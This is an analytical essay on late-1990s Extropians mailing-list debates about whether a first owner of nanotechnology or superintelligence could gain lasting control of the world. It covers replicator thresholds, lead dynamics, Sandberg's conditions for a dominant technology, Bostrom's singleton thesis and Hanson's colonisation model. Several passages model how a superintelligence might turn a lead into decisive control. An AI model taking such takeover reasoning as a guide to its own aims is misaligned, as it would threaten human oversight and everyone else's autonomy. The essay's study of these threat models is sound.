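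On 31 August, Feynman agreed that somebody could finish such a design fairly quickly, but he denied that it showed much about nanotechnology. The Life world is perfect, so engineering there reduces to mathematics, and Conway's machine works in infinite empty space. A single wrong cell would destroy any Life machinery Feynman had seen. Gray goo would have to work in the wild without natural molecules clogging its cogs and conveyor belts, and he saw no way to ensure this except to put it in the world and find out what failed.

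He added that even a bad replicator has to reach a minimum standard. If it usually breaks down before it has made a copy, its numbers cannot grow. In symbols, if a machine works for an average time $T_f$ before it fails and takes an average time $T_c$ to make each copy, it leaves about

$$\frac{T_f}{T_c}$$

copies behind, and the population grows only if this is more than one. Feynman compared the problem with launching a satellite, since a rocket that reaches 90 percent of orbital speed is no use at all. This means that early replicators might give no warning by working a little. A laboratory could spend years on machines that made 0.9 copies each and then, after a small improvement, have one that made 1.1. The threshold supports Feynman on the difficulty of the task, but it is awkward for his picture of a gradual climb.

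Bostrom suggested on 1 September that designers could seal the delicate parts off from their surroundings. They could also run three replicators together and have another unit compare the results, destroy any machine whose result differed from the other two and order a replacement. He admitted that too much noise would defeat this. His better answer was that replicators would not need to live in the wild. A country that could produce unlimited military equipment in large tanks, practically for free, would have an immense advantage even if none of its replicators could survive outside. Feynman had already written that a machine confined to a sterile tank of very pure ingredients would be easier to design but far less powerful economically and militarily. Confinement would make gray goo far less powerful, but it would not obviously do the same to a weapons factory.

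Mark Grant unintentionally strengthened this reply. He doubted that self-replicating weapons would be much use, because carrying copying machinery would put them at a disadvantage against weapons that left the factory behind. Modern fighters, he noted, do not carry an aeroplane factory on every mission. If he was right, the tanks would be the more dangerous use of replicators, and Feynman could not count on the difficulties replicators would face in the wild to hold the leader back.

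Bostrom conceded several other points. He had called Drexler's parts optimised designs, but Feynman told him they were more or less the first ones that did not explode in simulation, and were designed without regard to how anyone would make them or how often they would fail. "I stand corrected," Bostrom wrote. On 2 September he defended the comparison with cars by arguing that designers could begin with anything on four wheels that moved and steered, and need not match the cars on the market. Adams replied that even this was too optimistic. According to estimates by the mathematician John von Neumann, a well-designed replicator would need about 250,000 parts, even in a tank of half-processed materials, which would make it about as complicated as a modern car and much more complicated than an early one.

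Bostrom accepted that on 3 September and thought further analogies would not help. He asked whether anybody could estimate the genius-years required, at least to an order of magnitude, allowing for better computers. He supposed that reliable positioning of atoms might come within a few years and self-replicators ten or fifteen years after that, perhaps in 2015, with most of the progress in the last few frantic years. Nobody has yet built a self-replicator, and the genius-years required are no better known now than when he asked. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by an American charity evaluator, still found no consensus that the technology was feasible.

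### Could the others catch up?

Feynman also had to explain why a lead would shrink, since the leader might do the work faster than anyone else even if every stage took thousands of genius-years. He argued that each stage would require massive resources, which the leader could raise only by selling products or threatening people. Both are highly visible, and once the world saw how much power could be gained, everyone would work frantically to catch up. He pointed out that companies other than Ford make cars and countries other than Britain have railways.

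Bostrom thought a leader could hide much more than that. It could sell products of nanotechnology without revealing how they were made, or give its own military better computers and sell nothing. He later suggested selling medicines that other companies could already make, but only at great cost. Buyers would not necessarily learn that a new kind of factory existed. And if every group worked equally hard, the leader should keep its lead.

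Damien R. Sullivan, who later compared companies with superhuman minds, raised the next objection in messages he signed but sent from an account called "The Low Golden Willow". He wrote that Bostrom seemed to assume a number of isolated laboratories, one of which gained a vital lead and kept it. The other laboratories, he argued, could collaborate, most easily by publishing their results as scientists normally do, and so apply more brainpower to the problem than the leader had. He claimed that this would eliminate the lead, but did not expect it to put them in front.

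Bostrom replied that the leading laboratory could collaborate too, and would be a more attractive partner. This is a good answer. If the leader employs 30 percent of the world's experts, the rest have more than twice as many, but only if they all work together, and any one of them might do better by joining the leader. But the leader would then be sharing its lead, because it would have to give its partners something, presumably knowledge or a share of the power. Feynman saw this at once and welcomed it as a way to spread the knowledge. A week later Bostrom himself said that the dominant power could include everybody willing to cooperate, which he hoped would be most of the world.

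Feynman's strongest argument about catching up was that followers need only a vague idea of what worked to avoid the many failed approaches a pioneer has to try. In 1940 no government knew which new weapons would prove useful. Germany put enormous effort into ballistic missiles and rocket planes, while Britain and the United States worked on radar, codebreaking computers and the atomic bomb. After 1945, the Soviet Union knew which weapons to pursue and caught up quickly, despite a ruined economy and what Feynman called a crazed government. He added that in business the second company to make a new product often comes to dominate the market.

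The Soviet example is a little less clear-cut than he made it sound. Soviet scientists had begun a small bomb project during the war, and spies gave them much more than a vague outline. Their first bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed an American design. This is good evidence that a determined follower can catch up, but a follower of a nanotechnology project might have no such spies. Catching up also took the Soviets four years. The United States did not try to conquer the world in that time, but it had only a small number of bombs, and a nanopower might have a weapon it could copy overnight.

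On 31 August, Bostrom drew on Drexler's distinction between knowing what and knowing how. A group that learns a rival has a working sapphireoid assembler knows what is possible, and perhaps roughly what kind of thing it is, but not how to make one. Bostrom granted that followers would progress faster than the leader had at the same stage, but the leader would have moved further ahead by then. Feynman's argument required followers to progress faster than the leader was progressing at the same time.

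### One step might be enough

Bostrom also argued that the leader could win even if its lead did not grow. The military gap between successive stages of technology might vary widely, he wrote, so even if progress were long and slow, a slight advance would at some point bring a huge military payoff. The first group to make that advance would easily defeat a rival only one generation behind.

An invented number shows why Feynman's ladder does not remove this danger. Suppose that a diamondoid force is worth a million times as much as a nylonoid one of the same size. The ladder has four steps between them, so if each contributes equally, it multiplies the force by

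$$\left(10^6\right)^{1/4} \approx 32.$$

Gubrud thought that an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. Keeping every step down to a factor of three would take about thirteen equal steps. Engineers would presumably also improve their machines within each stage, which might break the four steps into many small ones. But a single step that rivals could not survive would be enough to make Bostrom's case and defeat Feynman's.

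In his message of 31 August, Bostrom tried to state the disagreement exactly by imagining a sequence of discoveries, with the leader and its competitors at different points along it. He considered any point at which the leader has a destructive replicator and a good defence against nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional attack. On his reading, Feynman had to maintain that at every such point the competitors can already build a defence against that replicator, or have a replicator of their own that the leader cannot stop, or both.

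Bostrom doubted Feynman's claim about the balance of forces for two reasons. The first was design-ahead, the stock of finished plans that Drexler had described. The second was that better technology shortens the time needed to design the next generation, so a lead of six months, for example, becomes a larger and larger technical gap. He expected this to happen by the time machine intelligence began to develop, if not sooner. He also argued that even if Feynman were right, a balance of forces would not guarantee stability, and he borrowed Drexler's example of two perfectly matched men pointing guns at each other's heads.

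The best reply to these arguments was that rivals would still have nuclear weapons. Sullivan observed that a leading power could still be attacked with them, which would make declaring nanotechnological war somewhat unattractive. Feynman thought a nanopower's enemies would have at least nuclear weapons, and at best nanotechnology only one generation behind its own. Bostrom agreed that nuclear weapons would probably deter attack in the early stages, but not necessarily later. This is why he included the condition about the leader's defences. A one-stage lead is decisive only if it also lets the leader protect itself from the weapons its rival already has.

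On 3 September, under the heading *Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, Bostrom listed four points that he hoped he and the others nearly agreed on. One was that a nanopower without ethical motives would benefit from eliminating its competition if it could. Feynman replied that he utterly disagreed, and that he had been quiet for a few days only because of an ear infection. Anders Sandberg thought the list was biased towards Bostrom.

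### What a six-month lead is worth

Feynman and Bostrom did agree on one important point. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence could do a thousand genius-years of work in a short time. If it came before nanotechnology, or early in nanotechnology's development, the tools would be the only bottleneck, and the technology would mature almost instantly. "I entirely agree," Feynman answered. This is surprising, because he had just explained that simulation is never enough and that engineers have to put a thing out in the world, watch it break and redesign it. A superintelligence would have to do that too, and it might spend more time waiting for results than thinking.

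The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that each of Feynman's four steps takes 5,000 person-years of design, as OS/360 did, and that 100 artificial minds do the work at 1,000 times human speed:

$$\frac{5{,}000}{100 \times 1{,}000} = 0.05 \text{ years} \approx 18 \text{ days}.$$

If no laboratory work were necessary, the leader's minds would get from protein to diamondoid machines in 73 days. A rival that had equally good minds but started six months later would not have begun by then, and would still have only protein.

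If each step also needs one year of laboratory work, which no amount of thinking can shorten, the four steps take about 4.2 years. When the leader reaches diamondoid, the rival already has sapphireoid and is six months from finishing. The result changes again if each new assembler speeds up experiments, as Drexler expected. In this case, the laboratory work is assumed to take a year at the first step, then six months, three months and six weeks. For comparison, the table includes a human project in which 1,000 engineers need five years of design and one year of laboratory work at each step.

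| Who does the design, and how long the laboratory work takes | Time to diamondoid | What a rival six months behind has by then |
|---|---|---|
| Fast minds, no laboratory work | 73 days | Nylonoid, and it has not started |
| Fast minds, one year at every step | 4.2 years | Sapphireoid |
| Fast minds, one year at first, then half as long each time | 2.1 years | Kevlaroid, nine days before it reaches quartzoid |
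| 1,000 engineers, one year at every step | 24 years | Sapphireoid |

In the third case, the same six months amounts to slightly more than two stages, which is the effect Bostrom described. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether better machines would shorten the experiments as well as the design work, which neither man tried to estimate.

Feynman's argument about blind alleys suggests instead that the lead would shrink. If fast minds still need a year in the laboratory for every step, and each step the leader completes teaches the rival enough to halve its remaining work on that step, the lead falls from six months to three, then to about six weeks, three weeks, and finally eleven days when the leader reaches diamondoid. If the leader can keep its methods secret, as Bostrom thought possible, the lead stays at six months.

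A lead of eleven days might still be enough. With Drexler's copying time of about 17 minutes, the leader's replicators could use up all the raw material anyone could supply long before the eleven days were over. But the leader would then have to turn the replicators into weapons that worked the first time, and use them against a rival with sapphireoid machines and probably nuclear missiles. A cautious government might well spend the eleven days on tests. Six months would leave time for tests, production and attack, though the rival would probably anticipate some of it.

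All these cases assume that the rival also has fast minds. A rival with only human engineers would need six years for the first step, kevlaroid, while the leader would reach diamondoid in 4.2 years, even if each step required the full year of laboratory work. A lead in artificial intelligence could therefore be decisive even when a six-month lead in nanotechnology would not be. The lead in artificial intelligence would last only until someone else could build, buy or steal similar minds, and nobody in the 1997 thread discussed how long that would take.

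## What would a technology have to do to give its first owner control of everyone else?

Whether a lead of eleven days or six months is enough depends on what the leader can do with it. Anders Sandberg addressed this in his comment for the 1998 symposium, which More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* as "Singularity and the Growth of Differences". He observed that some discussions of the singularity ended up with a *dominant technology*, meaning one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. People had proposed superintelligence, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons. Sandberg was sceptical of all three, because he thought a dominant technology would have to meet four conditions:

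1. No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding from the owner or infiltrating its organisation.
2. The owner is so far ahead that it can prevent anyone else from developing the same technology or a competing one.
3. The owner can detect attempts to develop one.
4. The owner is clearly willing to use the technology to gain control, even if desperate groups might hit back irrationally.

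Sandberg stated all this in one sentence and did not argue for it. The standard is high because he had lasting control in mind. An owner who only wanted to kill everyone else would not need to know who was doing research.

### The American monopoly

Sandberg's evidence was the history of nuclear weapons. The United States had them first but could not control their development worldwide. The nuclear powers later discouraged other countries from building bombs, but he thought this had not produced an imbalance of power.

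The American nuclear monopoly began with the first test in July 1945 and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. For most of that time the American arsenal was tiny. The US Department of Energy (1993) counts 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The Energy Secretary released these early official figures only in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949, but the pattern is the same. By the official count, the whole 1949 arsenal had an explosive power of 4.19 megatons, less than a third that of the largest American hydrogen bomb test in 1954.

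On 6 September 1997 Mark Grant argued on the Extropians list that nuclear weapons would not have been enough for the United States to conquer the Soviet Union. The bombs could have devastated large parts of the big Soviet cities, but the United States would then have needed infantry to capture them, and past invasions of Russia had gone badly. A committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon had reached a similar conclusion in May 1949. It estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make it surrender. Grant also pointed to infiltration, noting that some of the scientists who built the bomb had passed information to the Soviet Union because they saw the danger of a world with only one nuclear power.

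The United States also lacked the means to prevent a rival project. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority control atomic energy and send inspectors into every country, but the Soviet Union refused and kept working on its own bomb. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris five days after the Soviet test, but American intelligence had not followed the work that led to the bomb. The Central Intelligence Agency had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

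The last condition is that the owner be willing to attack. In the 1997 thread, Hal Finney raised the monopoly as a test case for whether a power with a temporary advantage should strike first. Bostrom replied the next day that the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had both favoured a pre-emptive strike, but that none took place. He found Russell's support surprising and described him as otherwise a pacifist.

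In a 1947 speech quoted in *Russell and Preventive War*, Russell suggested that the rest of the world should insist on international control of atomic energy "to the point of going to war on this issue". He expected the Soviet government to give way, so he was recommending a threat, although he later conceded that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* describes him as a non-absolute pacifist, someone who opposes most wars but not all, which makes the speech less surprising.

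President Truman's government never adopted a policy of preventive war, so willingness was missing, as were Sandberg's other three conditions. But its absence is much harder to interpret than the other failures. In 1947, when the Soviet bomb was still two years away, the United States had 13 atomic weapons and no good way to win. By the time it had 170, it had lost its monopoly. We learn very little from this about what a government would do if it could disarm its rivals quickly and at little risk to itself.

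### Gunpowder in 1337

Grant had first made the historical argument as a joke on 26 August 1997, by rewriting Bostrom's remark about the first nanopower and world dominion as two messages, supposedly from the Extropians lists of parallel universes. In the message dated 1937, somebody thinks the first nuclear power will probably obtain world dominion. In the one dated 1337, somebody thinks the same about the first gunpowder power.

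Grant argued that people had repeatedly expected a new technology to let its owner take over the world, and it had not happened. As long as several groups can develop the technology, he said, a balance of power soon forms. The one exception he allowed was that a single group might by now be powerful enough to prevent competing research. Bostrom replied that this possibility was one of his main reasons for expecting a single winner. He added that the stronger of two nanotechnology powers could destroy the weaker and easily repair its own war damage.

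Yudkowsky answered Grant on 28 August. He wrote that nanotechnology, unlike gunpowder, could "utterly subdue the enemy within days". He thought we could have done the same with nuclear weapons, "but we didn't". He added that nanotechnology reproduces, so everyone can have it. If three or four powers had it, he expected the situation to be about as stable as the existing nuclear one, adjusted for the chance that a first strike would succeed. If more than a hundred had it, he thought it would be as if everyone owned a nuclear arsenal, and he concluded that we would be doomed.

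Harmon's estimate counts against Yudkowsky's remark about nuclear weapons, at least while the monopoly lasted. Yudkowsky's point about reproduction is also an odd answer to Grant, because if everyone can have nanotechnology, its first owner has not kept control of it. He had stopped discussing the danger that one power would win and was now arguing that too many would be armed.

A machine that can copy itself helps a thief as well as its owner. The owner can use it to turn a small lead into a large arsenal, but anyone who steals one machine can grow it into a factory. Soviet engineers had a stolen bomb design and still had to spend years building reactors and processing plants to make the material for their bomb. A spy who stole a working replicator and its instructions might need only energy and raw materials.

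Eric Watt Forste complained the next day that a nonexistent technology could not subdue anyone. Like Feynman, he expected it to mature slowly. The first designs would be crude and so easy to counter, perhaps with a blowtorch, and scientists who published their results would probably keep up with anyone working in secret. He thought governments could change that by putting large amounts of tax money into secret projects, as the US National Security Agency did with cryptography.

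In both of Grant's examples, rivals could get the new weapon in time, which might not be true of nanotechnology. In 1337 several European kingdoms already had guns or could soon get them, and craftsmen made each gun separately. Sides that could not get new weapons in time sometimes lost badly. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery lost about fifty men and killed more than ten thousand. Britain did not come to rule the world, because France, Germany and others had similar guns. History therefore supports Grant when rivals can copy a weapon before its owner defeats them, but a new technology could leave them too little time to do so.

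Production speed is the clearest difference. Between 1945 and 1949 the American stockpile grew 85-fold, which means that it doubled about every seven and a half months. Replicators with Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds would grow by the same factor in under two hours:

$$\log_2 85 \times 1{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 6{,}400 \text{ seconds}.$$

The American nuclear monopoly ended before the United States had enough bombs to win. A state with mature replicators could build as many weapons as its materials allowed within days, while its rivals were still learning of the breakthrough. But it would first have to test and improve the replicators until they worked well, and that work would go at about the speed of any other engineering project.

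A fast arsenal would not remove all the risks of attacking. Finney suggested on 4 September 1997 that nanotechnology might be so thorough that no cells of resistance could survive. He imagined gray goo with built-in limits of time and area, which would destroy everything in a region and then break down into useful raw materials. The next day, Peter McCluskey argued that a first strike makes sense only if the attacker can reliably predict the outcome. If the enemy has hidden defences, the attack may leave a powerful opponent with a much stronger reason to destroy the attacker. McCluskey's argument is better, because a weapon that destroys everything in one region is useless against a laboratory elsewhere that the attacker doesn't know about.

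Finney did not expect most first owners to attack anyway. In his message of 2 September, he wrote that most people with the power to destroy the world would not use it, and that few would kill innocent people just because they might become competitors. He expected the first laboratories to work on defences instead. In his post of 5 September, Bostrom described a less drastic course than killing, in which states unwilling to cooperate would have to give up their military power and the dominant group would make sure they never obtained dangerous nanotechnology. A government that would never consider exterminating anyone might well be willing to disarm other states in this way.

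### Applying the conditions

Sandberg doubted that nanotechnology or superintelligence would be dominant, mainly because either would emerge amid plenty of earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes. He did not apply his other conditions to each technology. In the table, "Sandberg" marks his own judgements and "Inferred" marks conclusions drawn here from the other writers' arguments.

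| Condition | Nanotechnology | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can stop it | **Sandberg:** people who can make powerful devices may not be able to use them efficiently. **Inferred:** early machines would fail this test, but mature ones might pass if they could also stop nuclear missiles | **Inferred:** it fails while it depends on other people for electricity and chips, but might pass once it has its own industry |
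| The owner can prevent rival development | **Sandberg:** unlikely, because there will be competitors and prototypes, and because people will have strong economic reasons to spread it | **Sandberg:** unlikely, because there will be competitors and prototypes. **Inferred:** possible if self-improvement turns a few weeks' lead into a very large one |
| The owner can detect rival development | **Inferred:** difficult at first, because a laboratory can be small, but easier with huge numbers of tiny sensors | **Inferred:** large computer centres are easy to find, but a stolen copy of a program is not |
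| The owner is willing to use it | **Inferred:** uncertain, because people would have to give the order | **Inferred:** depends on the machine's goals, or on its owners' goals if they control it |

A technology could still give its first owner control even if competitors were working on it too. Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan all did some work on atomic bombs during the Second World War, yet the United States was the only nuclear power for four years. Earlier research and competition tend to shorten a monopoly, but they don't prevent one. If a technology could give its owner control within a week, four years would be more than enough.

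An owner might also begin with only some of the conditions and use them to get the rest. Russell, for example, proposed using the threat of war to get international inspectors into the Soviet Union, which would have made it possible to detect and stop a secret bomb project. In 1947 the threat was not strong enough. A nanopower that could shoot down every missile could demand inspections much more convincingly, and might never have to fight.

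### How advantages grow and spread

Whether the leader can stay far enough ahead depends on how quickly its advantage grows and how quickly it spreads to others. Sandberg had tried to model this before the symposium, in a post to the list on 26 February 1998. He imagined a slightly less bright neighbour falling further and further behind, and turned the idea into equations.

Suppose that there are $N$ groups and that $Y_n$ measures the technological and economic capability of group $n$. Each group grows at a rate $g$ through its own efforts. It also learns from the total capability of all the groups at a rate $s$, and pays a cost for sharing, which depends on $c$:

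$$\frac{dY_n}{dt} = gY_n + s\left(\sum_i Y_i - NcY_n\right).$$

If we subtract the equation for one group from the equation for another, the learning term cancels, and the gap between them follows

$$\frac{d(Y_i - Y_j)}{dt} = (g - scN)(Y_i - Y_j).$$

The gap can shrink when the leader has to give up a lot to share. When sharing takes almost nothing from the leader, as when somebody puts a paper on the internet, $c$ is close to zero and the gap grows at nearly the full rate $g$, however much the leader shares. Sandberg thought sharing was becoming easier. He concluded that differences would probably grow as change sped up, and that the leaders could close the gap only by slowing themselves down.

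This is correct for the absolute gap, but in a struggle for power the ratio usually matters more, and by that measure Sandberg's equations are more reassuring than he realised. Summed over all the groups, they give a total capability that grows at the rate $g + sN(1-c)$. This is $sN$ faster than any gap grows, so if there is any learning at all, every gap shrinks as a share of the total. Suppose that two groups start at 10 and 1, grow by 10 percent a year on their own, learn at 2 percent a year and lose nothing by sharing. After twenty years they are at about 124 and 57. The gap has grown from 9 to 67, but the ratio has fallen from 10:1 to about 2:1.

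If the leader keeps everything secret, $s$ is zero and the ratio stays at ten to one. It never rises, because the model gives every group the same growth rate. The people who feared a runaway leader were assuming that capability itself raises the growth rate, as when a more intelligent program is better at improving its own code. A simple equation for this is

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^2.$$

With $a = 0.1$, a leader at 2 initially grows at 20 percent a year and a follower at 1 grows at 10 percent. After four years they are at 10 and 1.67, so the leader's advantage has grown from two to one to six to one. After five years the leader reaches infinity in this model, while the follower has just reached 2. This example assumes strong increasing returns, but Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth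 in current models. A self-improving technology would therefore differ from gunpowder if each improvement made the next one come sooner, and if rivals could not learn from the leader quickly enough to offset the leader's faster growth.

Sandberg also argued in the 1998 post that if groups range continuously from the most to the least advanced, no single one can easily control the rest, because several weaker groups can unite against it and will watch anyone who begins to pull ahead. He worried that a group might secretly plan a jump ahead, for example by developing nanomachines that could brainwash people. He thought the leading groups should demand openness from each other, since all of them had something to lose if one pulled ahead unnoticed.

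In his symposium comment, Sandberg wrote that technology spreads as people buy it, read about it in journals or learn it from others. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does comparatively well. Information is especially easy to share, because the person who sells or teaches it still has it afterwards. Sandberg's example was the mobile phone, which Swedes had nicknamed the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich owned one. By 1998 a sizeable part of the population had one, and it was no longer a status symbol. He noted that new technologies seemed to be spreading faster and faster.

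He added that how fast a technology spreads has to be compared with how fast new ones appear. If a new generation arrives every ten years and takes five years to spread, the slower users are half a generation behind. If a new generation arrives every six months and takes two years to spread, they are four generations behind, even though each one spreads more than twice as fast. The phone example also concerns people who use a technology, not those who make it. A country full of mobile phones may be unable to make one, and a nanopower could sell its products everywhere and still own the only factories.

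Vinge replied that geography would probably matter less in future, and that rich and poor areas might alternate from one city block to the next. He also doubted that latecomers would keep their traditional advantage of installing the newest equipment while the leaders were reluctant to scrap what they had already paid for. He expected new technologies to be so much better and so easy to install that the leaders would throw the old equipment away.

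### How small could the leading group be?

Sandberg gave another reason why nobody could get far ahead alone. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, and an advanced project may need specialists in many fields. A small group won't have them all, and hiring them would make it a large one. Sandberg thought one of the most interesting questions was how large a group would have to be to keep developing new technology indefinitely without outside help. He guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

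The atomic bomb project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, fewer than live in most small nations. It was far from self-sufficient, because it bought its steel, electricity and machinery from the rest of the American economy. But a group that wants power needs only one decisive advantage, and can buy everything else until it uses that advantage.

A superintelligence could make the necessary group much smaller. If its owners could copy a trained mind as often as they liked, they would have specialists in every field without hiring anyone. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge suggested that one sign of an approaching Singularity would be that the most effective research organisations were no longer badly short of scientists and engineers. The group might then consist of a few people and very many programs. But it would still depend on outsiders for physical power, as Benford had objected.

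## Would the transition have ended in one power or in several?

Nick Bostrom doubted that a leading group of a few people and very many programs would have rivals for long. From 1997 he argued on the Extropians list that the transition would probably end with one power in charge, and by 1998 he was calling that outcome a *singleton*.

### The singleton thesis

On 8 September 1998, Bostrom defined a singleton as a power that has no external competition and is limited only by physical nature and its own standards. His *singleton thesis* was that a permanent singleton would form "in the non-distant future". He was correcting Yudkowsky, who had credited him with predicting a noncompetitive ecology. Bostrom replied that a singleton has no outside rivals but could choose to have ruthless competition within it.

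On 22 November, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He associated the idea more with global efficiency than with having a single mind. A singleton could contain many independent human minds, but a world whose inhabitants wasted their resources competing with each other would not qualify. He left its aim open, and suggested it might simply be to let humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion.

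A week later, McCluskey (1998) suggested calling this "noncoercive world government" and remarked that the words probably sound odd together because it is difficult to have both. He had a point, because a power that stops everyone else from using force must be able to overpower anybody who tries. Liberal states have the same problem, but their citizens can emigrate and their neighbours can interfere.

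Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, settled on a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must have at least two powers:

- It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
- It has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or an upload that had made itself superintelligent. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach. A superintelligent singleton might only guarantee security and be almost invisible in daily life. Bostrom also counted a civilisation whose members had all come to hold the same basic values, or all followed a moral code that rewarded those who kept it.

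This broad definition makes the thesis easier to believe but less informative about the transition. If every culture on Earth slowly came to share the same values over ten thousand years, Bostrom would be right even though nobody had conquered anyone. The 2005 version also drops the date, claiming only that intelligent life from Earth will *eventually* form a singleton, which he thought more likely true than not.

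Bostrom's historical evidence was the growth of human organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. But the number of independent states has also grown. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. He also thought that better surveillance, reliable lie detectors and mind control would help a singleton to form, and that cryptography might hinder some kinds of singleton.

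He thought a singleton could prevent arms races and share out the benefits of a new technology before its first owner took them all. The main danger was that the singleton would be a bad one. A badly run state loses people and influence to its neighbours, who may also invade it or show its citizens a better way to live. Without neighbours, a bad singleton might last for ever if its security technology were good enough.

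### Merger or destruction

In the nanotechnology thread, on 27 August 1997, Bostrom had given his main reason for expecting a single power. He argued that a world of several powers could not last, even if the technology matured slowly. Either the powers would negotiate a merger, or the stronger would obliterate the weaker, rebuild itself immediately and expand into space at a good fraction of the speed of light. Two powers that failed to agree on a merger could both survive only if neither could be confident that it was the stronger, or if the stronger had an absolute ethical rule against attacking.

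The political scientist James Fearon had recently published an analysis of war that fits this case well, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon started from the fact that war destroys things, so that there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. Let $p$ be the stronger side's chance of winning everything, and $c$ the fraction of everything that the war would destroy. Both sides do better by agreeing if the stronger one gets a share $x$ such that

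$$p(1-c) < x < 1-(1-p)(1-c).$$

Suppose the stronger side has a 70 percent chance of winning, and a war would destroy a tenth of what they are fighting over. Both sides would then do better to settle than to fight, as long as the stronger side gets between 63 and 73 percent. The width of this range equals $c$, the fraction the war would destroy. Bostrom expected a nanopower to repair its war damage at once, which makes $c$ very small and leaves almost no settlement that both sides would prefer to war. He was right that easy repairs would make war more likely, though for a slightly different reason from the one he gave.

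Fearon's analysis also makes Bostrom's first condition look doubtful, because rivals who don't know which of them is stronger may still go to war. If both are cautious, they may decide not to risk it. But if each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 63 percent, and no division can satisfy both.

Even if the division is fair, a side that will be twice as strong next year can't easily be trusted to respect this year's borders, so the weaker side may prefer to fight now. A merger solves this problem only if neither partner keeps a separate army. Good had imagined American and Russian machines holding a summit and deciding to merge. Machines might be better at this than governments, since each could let the other inspect its program.

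The condition about ethics interested Hal Finney, who expected most first owners to have such scruples. In his post of 2 September 1997, he also considered two gentler ways of acting first. Yudkowsky had suggested scattering the whole population through space, where distance would protect each group from the others. Bostrom had suggested uploading everybody, whether they agreed or not, into a virtual world whose physical laws would stop them from hurting each other. Finney doubted that the first groups with nanotechnology would attempt either, because he thought the engineering was enormous and few people were arrogant enough to change all of human society without asking it.

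Finney was probably right about most people, but a peaceful world of several powers needs the restraint to continue. If a power has a 1 percent chance each year of abandoning it, the chance that it does so within a century is about 63 percent. A singleton needs to form only once, provided that it never breaks up. Suppose that a world of several powers has a yearly chance $a$ of turning into a singleton, and a singleton has a yearly chance $b$ of breaking up. In the long run, the world spends a fraction

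$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

of its time under one power. If the two chances are equal, that is half the time. Only if $b$ is zero does the singleton become certain and permanent. Every empire so far has eventually broken up, so the thesis of 1998 depends less on how easily the first owner could win than on whether new technology would allow it to stay in power for ever.

### Hanson's frontier

Robin Hanson had meanwhile modelled the colonisation of space without central control in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). In the model, colonists travel in "seeds" and settle at "oases" such as stars, where they build up resources and launch new seeds. Whoever lands first at an empty oasis keeps it. Hanson stressed, when he announced the paper on the list in March 1998, that nobody could enforce a claim to an oasis before getting there.

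The colonists have varied aims and are free to act on them. Most of them may not care about speed at all. But the ones who move fastest are the ones who reach the frontier, so after long enough it contains only colonists who travel at the greatest average speed that anyone can sustain. If a colony has built up resources $R$, each seed costs $C$, and $A$ seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, the number of survivors per colony is

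$$G = \frac{R}{C\,A}.$$

At the very front, $G$ has to be 1, meaning that on average only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony. If $G$ were any larger, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little further, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of the rest. The race for speed therefore uses up any surplus above 1.

Hanson calculated that a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. This follows if the danger is the same for every light-year. The number of seeds needed then grows exponentially with distance, so halving the danger reduces the number needed to its square root. The model may also explain why we see no aliens. A wave of colonists may have passed through our region long ago and left most of its resources unused, because anyone who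 stopped to exploit them fell behind.

Bostrom had this waste in mind when he wrote in November 1998 that Hanson's scenario was incompatible with a singleton. Dan Clemmensen had already objected on 20 July that Hanson's model took for granted that superintelligence would want to expand and that there would be more than one. He suggested that a superintelligence might study the same argument and conclude that all superintelligences would want to merge. Hanson answered the next day that he assumed only that some parts of our descendants would expand, in varying ways. He was puzzled by the idea of a grand "singular" entity in which no part ever copied itself or changed. He added that human cultures have a lot of control over what they teach their children to want, but that competition has still had a large effect on which cultures survive.

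Wei Dai, another member of the list, had asked in March whether competition would be felt only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted this would last long, but said somebody would need to build a model to find out. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. But *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raises the possibility that ships could cross very long distances in one flight. There would then be few generations, and competition might favour other strategies.

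Hanson's later remarks bring him closer to Bostrom than the dispute suggests. Hanson (2003) wrote that nobody can take over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he argued that the character of future colonists would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. He and Bostrom could therefore agree about the consequences of central control and of its absence, though they differed about which was more likely.

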